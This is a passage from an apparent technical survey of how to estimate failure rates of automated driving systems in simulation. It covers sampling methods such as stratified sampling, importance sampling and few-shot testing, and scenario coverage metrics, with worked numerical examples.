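If a given scenario always ends the same way in simulation, P(F | x) is either 0 or 1, and μ is the combined exposure of all the scenarios that the system fails. For cut-ins, μ is a rate per cut-in, so converting it to failures per kilometre requires knowing how often cut-ins happen. If μ is 0.00059 and the car meets one cut-in every 10 km, it fails at a cut-in about once every 17,000 km.

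Most published estimates cover particular logical scenarios rather than the whole operational design domain, according to *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025). Calculating an overall rate would require knowing how often each scenario type occurs.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) argues that proving a system always drives correctly is infeasible because "correct" is so hard to define. For example, a car might run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it and endanger nobody. The paper instead proposes estimating the probability that a measure of safety falls below a threshold in normal traffic.

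### Drawing tests from traffic

The simplest method, crude Monte Carlo sampling, draws n scenarios at random according to their exposure and divides the number of failures by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals μ, but a single estimate can be far off. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(μ(1 − μ)/n).

Suppose that cut-ins fall into three clusters:

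| Cluster | Share of cut-ins | Failure rate | Contribution to μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Close | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Hard braking | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.00059 |

If the tester runs one random test per cluster, the system passes all three tests about 95% of the time (0.999 × 0.95), even though it fails one in twenty hard-braking cut-ins. With 1,000 tests drawn from traffic, the standard error is 0.00077, which is larger than the failure rate μ, and 55% of such test sets contain no failure. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of μ, the tester would need about 169,000 tests, which would take 118 days of computing at one minute per test.

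The number of tests needed to estimate a failure rate with a given relative error is inversely proportional to that rate. If a system fails once in a million simulations, a relative error of 1% takes 10 billion simulations, according to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022).

### Drawing tests from each cluster

Stratified sampling draws a chosen number of tests from each cluster, calculates each cluster's failure rate and adds up the rates, weighted by the clusters' shares of traffic. With Wᵢ for the share of cluster i, fᵢ for its failure rate and nᵢ for its number of tests, the standard error is

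√( Σ Wᵢ² fᵢ(1 − fᵢ) / nᵢ )

The error is smallest when each nᵢ is proportional to Wᵢ√(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)), so a cluster should get more tests if it is common or if its results are hard to predict. The table shows how the division of 1,000 tests affects the error in the example.

| Division of the tests | Ordinary | Close | Hard braking | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random from all cut-ins | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 0.00077 |
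| Proportional to share | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.00075 |
| Equal | 334 | 333 | 333 | 0.00020 |
| Optimal | 0 | 566 | 434 | 0.00016 |
| 100 reserved for ordinary, the rest optimal | 100 | 510 | 390 | 0.00017 |

Dividing the tests proportionally among the clusters hardly helps, because only ten tests go to the cluster that causes most of the failures. With the optimal division, 1,000 tests give as precise an estimate as about 23,000 random ones. An equal division comes close to this, so most of the gain is possible without knowing the failure rates exactly.

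The stratified estimate is unbiased if the tester draws scenarios at random within each cluster, according to exposure, and tests every cluster that can produce failures. A fixed representative does not meet this condition. For the seven cut-ins used to compare representatives, a tester who always ran the medoid would always estimate a failure rate of 0, although the system fails two of the seven. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) likewise requires the concrete scenarios within each functional scenario to be representative of the real world, but it lets the tester choose how many to run for each functional scenario, and so run more for the demanding ones.

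The estimate also depends on accurate weights. If hard-braking cut-ins make up 2% of traffic instead of 1%, and ordinary cut-ins make up one percentage point less, the true rate is 0.00109, nearly twice the estimate. Rare clusters have the least certain weights. Among the 706 cut-ins that Alhuraish and colleagues recorded, a 1% cluster would have about seven members, give or take two or three. This uncertainty alone shifts the estimate by about 0.00019, more than the standard error of the 1,000 optimally divided tests. At that point, recording more traffic improves the estimate more than running more simulations.

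### The cluster that gets no tests

The optimal division gives the ordinary cluster no tests because its failure rate is assumed to be 0. But that rate is a guess, perhaps from an earlier version of the software or a surrogate model, and without testing the cluster, the tester cannot find out whether the guess is wrong.

Suppose a software update makes the system fail in one of every 1,000 ordinary cut-ins. The true failure rate rises to 0.00149, but the optimal division still gives an estimate of about 0.00059 with a standard error of 0.00016, which is too low by more than five standard errors. Running more tests with the same division would shrink the standard error but leave the estimate wrong.

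Reserving 100 tests for the ordinary cluster barely reduces precision, as the last row of the table shows, but those tests would have less than a one in ten chance of catching this fault. A cluster that makes up most of traffic can account for most of the failure rate even if the system almost never fails in it. To show with 95% confidence that the ordinary cluster adds no more than 0.00059 to the total, the tester needs about 4,600 ordinary cut-ins without a failure.

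Some published methods leave out easy scenarios. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* describes tests on an empty road as mostly uninformative for a mature system, but acknowledges that a large margin of error then remains. The competency test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws no cut-ins from its mildest risk level, where the vehicle hardly needs to react, and sets the risk there to zero.

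Yet Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This suggests that failures in ordinary driving add up to many crashes, though it doesn't show that ordinary driving is riskier per kilometre, since most driving is ordinary. Liu and colleagues include ordinary traffic in a separate test for estimating the crash rate.

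### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution that the tester chooses, called the proposal and written q(x), and multiplies each result by p(x)/q(x). If the proposal makes a scenario ten times as common as it is in traffic, a failure in it counts a tenth as much. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ P(F | xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the scenarios drawn. A scenario x comes up with probability q(x) and then contributes P(F | x) p(x)/q(x). In the average, q(x) cancels and leaves the sum of P(F | x) p(x), which is μ.

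The cancellation works only if q(x) is above zero wherever the system can fail in real traffic. Scenarios with q(x) = 0 are never tested, so no weight can account for their failures, and the estimate converges to the contribution of the scenarios that the proposal can draw. For example, a proposal that draws only cut-ins with closing gaps leaves out about nine-tenths of the cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars. It would miss every failure among them, such as a crash with a car that merges at a safe speed and then brakes.

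A very small q(x) causes a different problem. Suppose the tester draws ordinary, close and hard-braking cut-ins with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The weights are then 4.5, 0.225 and 0.025. If the system never fails in ordinary cut-ins, 1,000 tests give a standard error of 0.00018. If it fails in one of every 1,000 ordinary cut-ins, the estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error rises to 0.0020, compared with 0.0012 for crude sampling. In 82% of such test sets, no ordinary cut-in fails, so the estimate stays near 0.00059, which is too low but looks precise. In the others, each ordinary failure adds 0.0045.

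The best possible proposal distribution draws only scenarios that the system fails, in proportion to their exposure, so the weighted estimate from any test set equals μ exactly. Constructing it requires already knowing all the failures, so practical methods try to approximate it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that learning an approximation takes many examples of failures.

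Researchers have applied the method to driving since at least 2017. *From the Lab to the Street* (2017) contrasts it with worst-case testing, which helps a company find weaknesses but can't be used to estimate expected safety in traffic or set a fair insurance rate. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) estimated the failure rate of openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance software. The study counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, and found about one failure per 10,000 simulations, or one per 1,250 miles. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The perception software correctly gave its output a high uncertainty, but the planning software accelerated into the car ahead.

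A proposal distribution can also concentrate on one kind of failure and neglect the others. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) remedies this by finding the most likely scenario in each separate dangerous region and mixing proposals centred on all of them. The mixture still covers only the dangerous regions that the search has found.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned samplers on a commercial truck's planning software. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in while random noise shifted the position at which the truck perceived it. The truck never collided in 2,000 runs with ordinary random noise, which by itself shows only that the collision rate under that noise is probably below 0.0015. The first sampler, trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for likely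 noise that led to collisions, caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but Warner and colleagues warn that this method tends to find a single pattern of failure. The second, a generative model retrained on the most dangerous runs, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied and involved more likely noise. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision.

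These percentages measure how good each sampler is at causing collisions. They are not failure rates in traffic, and Warner and colleagues do not convert them into such rates.

### Spreading the tests evenly

Random draws tend to clump. If a tester draws ten gaps at random between 5 and 90 metres and divides that range into ten equal intervals, three or four of the intervals will be empty on average. *Life-long Learning and Testing for Automated Vehicles via Adaptive Scenario Sampling* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents each test as the centre of a sphere of similar scenarios. Random sampling places each sphere without regard to the others, so many overlap.

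A quasi-random sequence avoids this by placing each new point where earlier points are sparse. For the gap, a simple sequence repeatedly halves the range, and its first five values are 47.5, 26.3, 68.8, 15.6 and 58.1 metres. Similar sequences exist for several parameters. The tester can stop after any number of tests, which is harder with a grid.

The plain average of the results estimates the share of the scenario space in which the system fails, which can differ greatly from the failure rate. For example, cut-ins that require hard braking fill about 6% of the space of gaps and relative speeds. A system that failed exactly these would average 0.06 even if they made up only one in 10,000 real cut-ins. To estimate μ, the tester has to weight each result by the scenario's exposure, as in importance sampling with a uniform proposal.

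Even with these weights, an estimate from a fixed sequence has an error that repetition cannot reveal, because every run produces the same estimate. If the tester shifts the whole sequence by a random amount, wrapping points that leave the range back to the other end, the estimate becomes unbiased, and repeating it with new shifts shows how much it varies. Spreading the points evenly improves on random sampling most when there are few parameters and the outcome changes gradually. A sharp border between crashing and not crashing reduces the advantage.

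Ge and colleagues test in rounds, using the results of each round to guide the next. New spheres repel one another away from areas already covered, and testing stops when the spheres cover a set share of the space. The final score deducts a point for every critical scenario, regardless of how often it occurs in driving, so it is not a failure rate.

### Few-shot testing

An independent tester may have time for only 5 to 20 runs on a track. With so few runs, random methods are nearly useless, so *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* chooses a fixed set of cut-in scenarios by optimisation.

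The crash rates of its four surrogate models range from 0.00046 to 0.0049 per cut-in. The tester can run these simulated drivers through the whole scenario space, so their true rates are known. This makes it possible to check how well a small test set would have worked on each of them before the real vehicle runs a single test:

1. The tester places 5, 10 or 20 cut-ins at random in the space of gaps and relative speeds.
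2. The computer assigns every cut-in in the space to its nearest test. The combined exposure of a test's neighbours is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.
3. For each surrogate, the computer adds up the weights of the tests it crashes in and compares the total with its true crash rate.
4. The computer moves the tests step by step to reduce the largest of the four errors. It also penalises tests whose neighbours have different outcomes from their own.

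The real vehicle then runs only the chosen tests. If three tests had weights of 0.970, 0.028 and 0.002 and the vehicle crashed only in the last, the estimate would be 0.002. The optimised sets have few tests in the safe part of the space, where each represents a large neighbourhood, and many near the borders where the surrogates start to crash.

In the experiment, the vehicle under test was a fifth simulated driver of the same type as the surrogates but with different settings. The table shows the average error in the estimated crash rate over 100 runs of each method.

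| Method | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random from traffic | 0.01070 | 0.00861 | 0.00605 |
| Evenly spread | 0.00374 | 0.00283 | 0.00171 |
| Few-shot | 0.00111 | 0.00106 | 0.00085 |

The paper gives the vehicle's true crash rate as 0.0003, which is almost certainly a misprint for 0.003. A rate of 0.0003 would make the few-shot error at 20 tests nearly three times the true rate. The reported variance of random sampling fits 0.003 and is about ten times too large for 0.0003. In later work by the same group, a vehicle with a crash rate of 0.00297 produced nearly identical errors. If the rate is 0.003, the few-shot error at 20 tests is about 28% of the true rate.

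Random sampling does so badly because 20 random cut-ins contain no crash 94% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, while a single crash gives an estimate of 0.05, about 17 times too high. Always estimating zero without running any tests would give an error of 0.003, half that of random sampling. Evenly spread tests have a much smaller error than this only at 20 tests.

The few-shot error falls by less than a quarter between 5 and 20 tests, so most of the error probably comes from the difference between the vehicle and the surrogates. The method's estimates are more stable but no longer unbiased. A fixed set gives the same error each time the tester repeats it on the same vehicle, so repeating the tests does not reduce the error.

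Li and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbour rule with a learned similarity measure. With 20 tests, the average error was 12.6%, 13.9% and 23.1% for their three simulated vehicles, compared with 27.8%, 32.6% and 50.2% for the older method. Placing the tests well mattered at least as much as the learned measure. With ten tests placed without optimisation, the errors were 50% to 66%. Li and colleagues also generated 1,000 vehicles as mixtures of the four surrogates, and the error with ten optimised tests never exceeded the method's error bound of 0.00015. For the safest of these vehicles, that was 32% of the true rate.

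The tests add information beyond the surrogates' crash rates. If a tester ran no tests and reported the midpoint of those rates, 0.00268, the error would be 89% and 304% for two of the three vehicles. For the third, which has a true rate of 0.00297, the error would be only 10%, slightly less than with 20 tests.

A larger concern is that such surrogates may not resemble a real system. They use the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the car ahead. In Warner and colleagues' noisy cut-ins, the same type of model crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial truck software never crashed. Even the safest of Li and colleagues' three vehicles crashes in about one in 1,500 cut-ins, far too often for a car on public roads.

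### Recorded scenes with weights

A fixed test set can also come from recorded driving. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) selects 118 cases from 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes in a large American study of everyday driving. The method first spreads the cases across 48 features, such as speed and distance to the nearest vehicle, to include rare situations. It then weights the cases so that together they resemble the whole collection.

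Two imaginary systems each pass 113 of the 118 cases (96%), but their estimated crash risks are very different because the cases have different weights. One fails five rare cases, each with a weight below 0.001, and its estimated risk is 0.0001 times that of human drivers. The other fails five cases that are more common, and its estimated risk is almost 14 times the human risk.

The estimates are imprecise, however. When Qian and colleagues treated the human drivers themselves as the system under test, the result should have been 1. They got 1.18, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 3.14, so the scenario set could not reliably distinguish a system as safe as a human driver from one twice as dangerous.

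The weighting also has a problem that importance sampling avoids. Qian and colleagues include every recorded crash in the collection, which makes crashes far too common, and correct for this by scaling down the whole sum. This also shrinks the contribution of failures in ordinary driving, which they did not oversample. In the bad example, three of the failed cases had weights above 0.02 and involved little interaction with other traffic. If the weights are shares of driving, that system would crash in more than 6% of 15-second segments, or about once every four minutes. By comparison, fourteen times the human rate in the study would be one crash in about 26,000 miles.

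### Accelerated and adaptive testing

Liu and colleagues simulate continuous traffic instead of short scenarios and make the other road users more dangerous. At each moment, a model of human driving estimates how likely each nearby vehicle's possible manoeuvres are to cause a crash with the vehicle under test. The vehicle with the highest combination of likelihood and danger then becomes more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre, while the others drive normally. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios p/q for every step.

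A run's weight is a product of ratios, one for each step, so it can become extremely small or large. If a proposal doubles the probability of what happens at each of 20 steps, the weight is less than one in a million. If it halves the probabilities instead, the weight is more than a million, and a single crash outweighs all the other results. Changing only one vehicle's behaviour, and only at critical moments, keeps most of the ratios at 1.

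Liu and colleagues checked the simulation by comparing its rate of human crashes, 2.93 per million miles, with the 3.00 in Michigan's records. They then tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports a crash rate of 0.00301 per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation also exposed a fault that nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at one particular position, the system replanned its path and got stuck, a problem the developers then fixed.

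An earlier test of the same software, described in *TeraSim* (2025), found 0.00416 crashes per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate. Much of the apparent improvement since then comes from a change in the benchmark. *TeraSim* used 1.86 human crashes per million miles, and the newer figure of 3.00 would have lowered its ratio to about 1,400.

This experiment doesn't show how well the method works for a safe system. At 0.00301 crashes per mile, ordinary random simulation would produce 100 crashes, enough for a standard error of about 10%, in about 33,000 miles. A system as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles, which is when acceleration is needed. Both tests also gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so they could not reveal a failure to detect a car, which could cause a crash even in ordinary traffic.

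All of these proposals depend on a surrogate that may differ from the real system. Adaptive testing corrects the surrogate as results come in. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a neural network on a surrogate's failures to predict how likely each scenario is to cause one. It then tests mostly scenarios with a high predicted risk and uses the results to retrain the network or, if there are only a few, to adjust the weights in a mixture of models. The failure-rate estimate can stay unbiased during these changes if each result keeps the weight computed from the proposal its scenario was drawn from.

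To guard against failures that the network doesn't predict, Yang and colleagues draw a fixed share ε of the tests directly from natural traffic, which limits the weight of any result to 1/ε. If ε is 0.1 and the high-risk scenarios make up 1% of traffic, a failure among them has a weight of about 0.011, while a failure anywhere else has a weight of 10. One unexpected failure therefore outweighs 900 expected ones. This is appropriate because an unexpected failure shows that the network was wrong about the other 99% of traffic.

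Yang and colleagues state that this mixture covers all failure scenarios with probability one, which is true only if testing continues indefinitely. If a group of failures makes up one in a million scenarios and the network wrongly rates them as safe, the tester would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of finding one, ten times as many as with crude sampling.

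## How much of the scenario space a test set covers

Testing has to stop at some point, and the tester then needs to state how much of the scenario space the finished tests have reached. The usual answer is a ratio called coverage. The tester declares a space, divides it into parts and calculates

coverage = parts that the tests reach / parts declared

The tester chooses both the space and the division, so the score can change while the tests stay the same.

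### One test set, many scores

Suppose the declared space is all cut-ins with gaps of 10 to 40 metres at one closing speed, and the tester has run two of them, at 16 and 34 metres. The simplest measure of coverage divides the range of gaps into bins and counts the bins that contain a test.

A second measure does without bins. It finds the scenario that is worst served by the tests and reports how far it lies from the nearest one:

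max over all scenarios x of (min over all tests t of d(x, t))

Here d is whatever distance measure the tester has chosen. The result is a distance, not a percentage, and a smaller one means better coverage. According to the *Autonomous Systems* web page of NIST, the US national metrology laboratory, the scenario language Paracosm bases its coverage measure partly on test sequences that keep this distance small.

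A third measure uses recorded traffic. For N recordings r₁ to r_N and a tolerance ε, it is the share that have a test within the tolerance:

(number of recordings rᵢ with min over t of d(rᵢ, t) ≤ ε) / N

Take as recordings the seven cut-ins used earlier to compare representatives, with gaps of 12, 16, 20, 28, 30, 34 and 40 metres. The same two tests then get these scores:

| Measure | Setting | Score |
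|---|---|---|
| Share of bins hit | Bins of 15 m | 100% |
| Share of bins hit | Bins of 10 m | 67% |
| Share of bins hit | Bins of 5 m | 33% |
| Worst distance to a test | None | 9 m (at a gap of 25 m) |
| Share of recordings matched | Within 2 m | 29% |
| Share of recordings matched | Within 4 m | 71% |
| Share of recordings matched | Within 6 m | 100% |

The first score falls towards zero for any finite test set as the bins get smaller. The worst distance avoids this problem, but it is hard to keep small when there are many parameters. If the ranges of gap and closing speed are each scaled to length 1, a ten-by-ten grid of tests leaves no cut-in farther than 0.08 from a test. With ten parameters, the same guarantee requires more than 40 billion tests, even with the best placement.

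Measuring coverage by the share of recorded scenarios that a test set matches gives the most weight to common scenarios. A test set made up only of cut-ins in which the gap is not closing could match about 90% of the cut-ins recorded in front of Waymo's cars without testing emergency braking.

### Pairs of parameter values

The number of bins grows quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Pairwise coverage is much easier to achieve. It is the share of all pairs of values from two different parameters that occur together in at least one test. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten parameters and 25 pairs of values for each, which makes 1,125 pairs. One test contains 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least 25 tests.

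For six parameters with five values each, 25 tests are enough to cover every pair of values. With the values numbered 0 to 4, there is one test for each choice of a and b from 0 to 4. It sets the parameters to the remainders of a, b, a+b, a+2b, a+3b and a+4b after division by 5. The settings of any two parameters determine a and b, so each pair of values for those parameters occurs in exactly one test.

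The set extends to ten parameters if the last four take the same values as the first four. The only pairs still missing are those in which a parameter and its copy differ. Each of the four copied parameters has 20 such pairs, and 20 more tests can include them for all four at once. The resulting 45 tests contain all 1,125 pairs. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing driving software, builds such sets one scenario at a time, choosing each to add as many missing combinations as possible.

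The same 45 tests do much worse on larger combinations:

| Values that must occur together | Combinations | Share in the 45 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,125 | 100% |
| 3 | 15,000 | At most 36% |
| 4 | 131,250 | At most 7% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 0.0005% |

A failure that needs three particular values at once is therefore more likely to be missed than caught. NIST gives the example of a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode, which it attributes to four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car.

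Nobody knows how many factors a test set for driving has to combine. NIST reports that nearly all failures involve no more than six factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures. These findings come largely from ordinary software, which does not perform perception tasks such as recognising a truck against the sky.

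Klück, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, tried the method on two prototype emergency braking systems in simulation. Covering every pair took 978 tests, which also covered 42% of the triples. On the first system, none of these tests made the car hit the vehicle ahead, but a set of 21,418 tests that covered every triple produced this crash twice.

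The apparent success of triples may be due to the number of tests. Klück and colleagues also ran ten random sets of 978 tests each, and the crash occurred once in these 9,780 tests, about the same rate.

### Required and feasible numbers of tests

In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) converted the distance a car would have to drive for statistical proof into a number of scenarios. They then estimated how many scenarios a developer could simulate. The required number was about ten times as large.

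They propose narrowing the gap by testing the car's functions separately. They split driving into layers, such as detecting objects, classifying them, predicting their movements, planning a manoeuvre and carrying it out. Each layer gets its own pass criteria, which engineers derive from the requirements for the whole car.

The saving depends on a rule of thumb for the size of a test set. To cover all combinations of t parameters, a perfectly efficient set needs about as many tests as the product of the value counts of the t most finely divided parameters. Testing by layers can shrink this product in three ways:

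- Most parameters affect only some layers. The position of the sun matters for perception but not for braking.
- A simpler function may need a smaller t. Lowering t by one cuts the number of tests by about a factor of ten.
- One set of perception tests can serve several similar scenarios.

Amersbach and Winner applied this to nine motorway scenarios. It cut the number of tests by a factor of about 130 for combinations of three parameters, from 6.8 million to 50,000, and by a factor of about 20 for combinations of ten, from 6.7 × 10¹⁴ to 3.1 × 10¹³. At a minute per test on one computer, 50,000 tests take 35 days and 3.1 × 10¹³ take 59 million years. Whether the method makes testing feasible therefore depends almost entirely on t, the number of parameters combined, which they had to assume. They also chose the number of values per parameter by judgment, and argue that other choices would change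 the totals but have little effect on the comparison.

A more serious assumption, which Amersbach and Winner say still needs proof, is that layers that pass separate tests also work together. In the simulated openpilot crash, for example, the perception software correctly estimated high uncertainty, but the planning software accelerated anyway. Separate tests would catch this only if someone had thought to give the planner uncertain input.

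### Finer divisions lower the score

Coverage can also be measured over features instead of numerical parameters. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, describe a drive by features such as "T-junction", "oncoming traffic" or "pedestrian crossing", each with an exact logical definition. A scenario class is one combination of features, and coverage is the number of classes observed divided by the number possible. The paper arranges the features in a tree, which rules out some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a road with one lane.

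They simulated 1,104 hours of town traffic, cut them into 113,767 segments and scored the same segments with six trees:

| Features in the tree | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and traffic signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in all conditions | Over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and other road users | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

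A reader who saw only the first row would think the data were complete. The last row may understate how complete they are, because the tree cannot rule out every impossible combination, so some of the 3,702 missing classes may never occur on any road.

Schallau and colleagues find it more useful to list pairs of features that never occurred together. For example, stop signs never appeared in heavy traffic, and overtaking never coincided with a red light. A tester can decide whether each pair is worth simulating, but could hardly do this for 3,702 classes.

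Coverage also doesn't measure how often the tests reach each class, so a class seen once counts as much as one seen 11,000 times. With the tree for roads, signs and other road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained three-quarters of the segments.

### Two questions about a scenario database

In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) propose one measure of whether the scenarios in a database cover the operational design domain, and three measures of whether they cover everything relevant in the recordings they came from. They tried the measures on more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as "cut-in", from the highD recordings.

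For the first question, they attach tags to each scenario, such as "truck" or "vehicle at the left". With N(L, C) for the number of scenarios of category C that have tag L, the measure is

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

where the sum runs over every tag and category. The tester chooses n, the number of examples wanted for each combination. With 18 tags and ten categories there were 180 combinations, and the rarest had 12 examples. Coverage was therefore 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, that rarest combination contributes only 0.12 instead of 1.

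None of the 18 tags concerns weather, light or road layout, so the database could score 100% without containing a wet road. De Gelder and colleagues recommend taking the tags from the description of the operational design domain, but the tags would still miss any condition that the description omits.

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. In de Gelder and colleagues' data, this was about 75%. In the other moments, either no vehicle fitted any of the ten categories or there was no other vehicle. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the share to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues point out that replacing the whole list with "driving on a motorway" would do the same, although a tester would learn nothing from it.

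The next measure is harder to satisfy with vague categories. It is the share of vehicles coming within a chosen distance of the ego vehicle that play a main part in some scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, the share was 100% within 10 metres but lower within 15 metres, where the measure began to include the car in front of the car ahead. That car has no part in any of the ten categories, yet its braking can start a pile-up. A stricter version counts a vehicle only for the time when it is both close and part of a scenario, and its scores were generally a little lower.

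Improving coverage on one measure can reduce it on the other. For example, a new category for a rare manoeuvre accounts for more of the recordings, but it also adds tag combinations with few or no examples. De Gelder and colleagues do not say what score would be enough.

### Coverage tools from 2025 and 2026

Road recordings need labels before anyone can calculate coverage from them, and people take 10 to 15 minutes to label each scene. In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to label scenes from data that the car's perception software has already computed. The labels are 68 types of traffic conflict from a large American study of everyday driving. They trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes, used it to label 80,000 more, and trained the small network on those.

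On 2,000 test scenes, the small network had an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for its teacher. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that are reported. The network took 7.3 seconds per scene instead of 69.4, so 90,000 scenes would take about eight days of computing instead of 72.

Errors of this size matter most for rare types. If a type of conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes but the network wrongly reports it in one of every 1,000, it appears to be covered 90 times. A person should therefore check the scenes assigned to any type with few examples.

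*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic. It represents each scene as a graph whose nodes are road users and searches the graph for 18 patterns, such as a car leaving the lane and revealing another one ahead. The patterns cover 62% of the nodes.

The gaps in the simulation are more informative than this total. A car left the lane at an intersection in 8.2% of recorded scenes but only 0.3% of simulated ones. Following and overtaking occurred together in 15.2% of recorded scenes and 1.8% of simulated ones. A simulation can cover each pattern well on its own and still rarely combine them.

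Generated scenarios bring a further difficulty, because a tester may not get the scenario requested. In a world model, a neural network generates the surroundings as the ego vehicle drives, and a request for a pedestrian on a rainy night may produce a car in daylight. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore count a requested condition as covered only if it really occurred in a plausible run:

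valid coverage = requested bins reached by valid runs / requested bins

They requested 360 runs from such a generator, and 304 were completed in full. The generator completed 174 of the 180 runs meant to last 5 seconds, but only 130 of the 180 meant to last 7.5 seconds. Coverage calculated from the list of requests would have counted the 56 incomplete runs as well.

### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

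Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum (2023), in *PhysCov*, measured coverage by the shape of the free space that a vehicle could physically reach. In tests of two automated vehicles, this measure had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes. Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, found that their measures of a test set's diversity and coverage correlated strongly with the number of bugs it exposed in simulation.

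A correlation of this kind can be misleading, because a larger test set usually has both higher coverage and more failures. A fairer comparison gives every method about the same number of tests, as Klück and colleagues did. Their search method was a genetic algorithm that looked for short times to collision. The figures for search and random testing are averages over ten sets:

| Method | Pairs covered | Failures, first system | Failures, second system |
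|---|---|---|---|
| Search | About 75% | 198 | 397 |
| Random | 80% | 39 | 34 |
| Pairwise | 100% | 36 | 77 |

The method with the lowest coverage found by far the most failures. Pairwise testing did no better than random testing on the first system and about twice as well on the second.

Pairwise testing did better on variety. Klück and colleagues distinguished five types of crash. On the second system, the single pairwise set produced all five, while none of the twenty search and random sets produced a front collision with the second pedestrian. On the first system, the pairwise set produced four types, and one of the ten search sets produced all five. Search tends to return to a weakness it has already found, so a tester who wants many kinds of failure has reason to use both search and pairwise testing.

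Other experiments give coverage less support. Researchers who planted faults in a simple simulated road vehicle found that choosing tests to cover different situations was only very slightly better than choosing them at random, though they expect a larger benefit for mature software. Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, simulated pedestrians who step in front of a car. When there were few pedestrians, those with better decision-making produced more near-conflicts but covered fewer situations. This is partly because each test ended at the first near-conflict.

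Choosing tests for coverage alone can even fill a test set with worthless ones. Cui and colleagues had 1,219 dangerous-looking events from the TeraSim simulator, of which 230 were real failures of the driving software and 690 were artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the map. They chose 100 events in several ways:

| Rule for choosing | Coverage | Real failures | Artefacts or invalid |
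|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.24 | 15 | 55 |
| Coverage only | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| Risk only | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

WM-Cov combines coverage with risk and realism and penalises likely artefacts. Its perfect record is less impressive because the events already had risk and artefact scores before selection began. In an audit of 141 labels, exact agreement was only 41%, mostly because of disagreement over which failures were duplicates. The audit identified the artefacts correctly.

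*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, found that participants knew of no established method for deciding when scenario coverage is sufficient. Cui and colleagues suggest stopping when recent runs have added little coverage and no new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure rate is precise enough. In one of their examples, this happened after 66 runs. But runs also stop producing new results when the generator keeps repeating the same few situations, and a tester can't tell from the coverage curve alone whether this has happened or the tests have exhausted the space.

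## Whether the list of scenario types is complete

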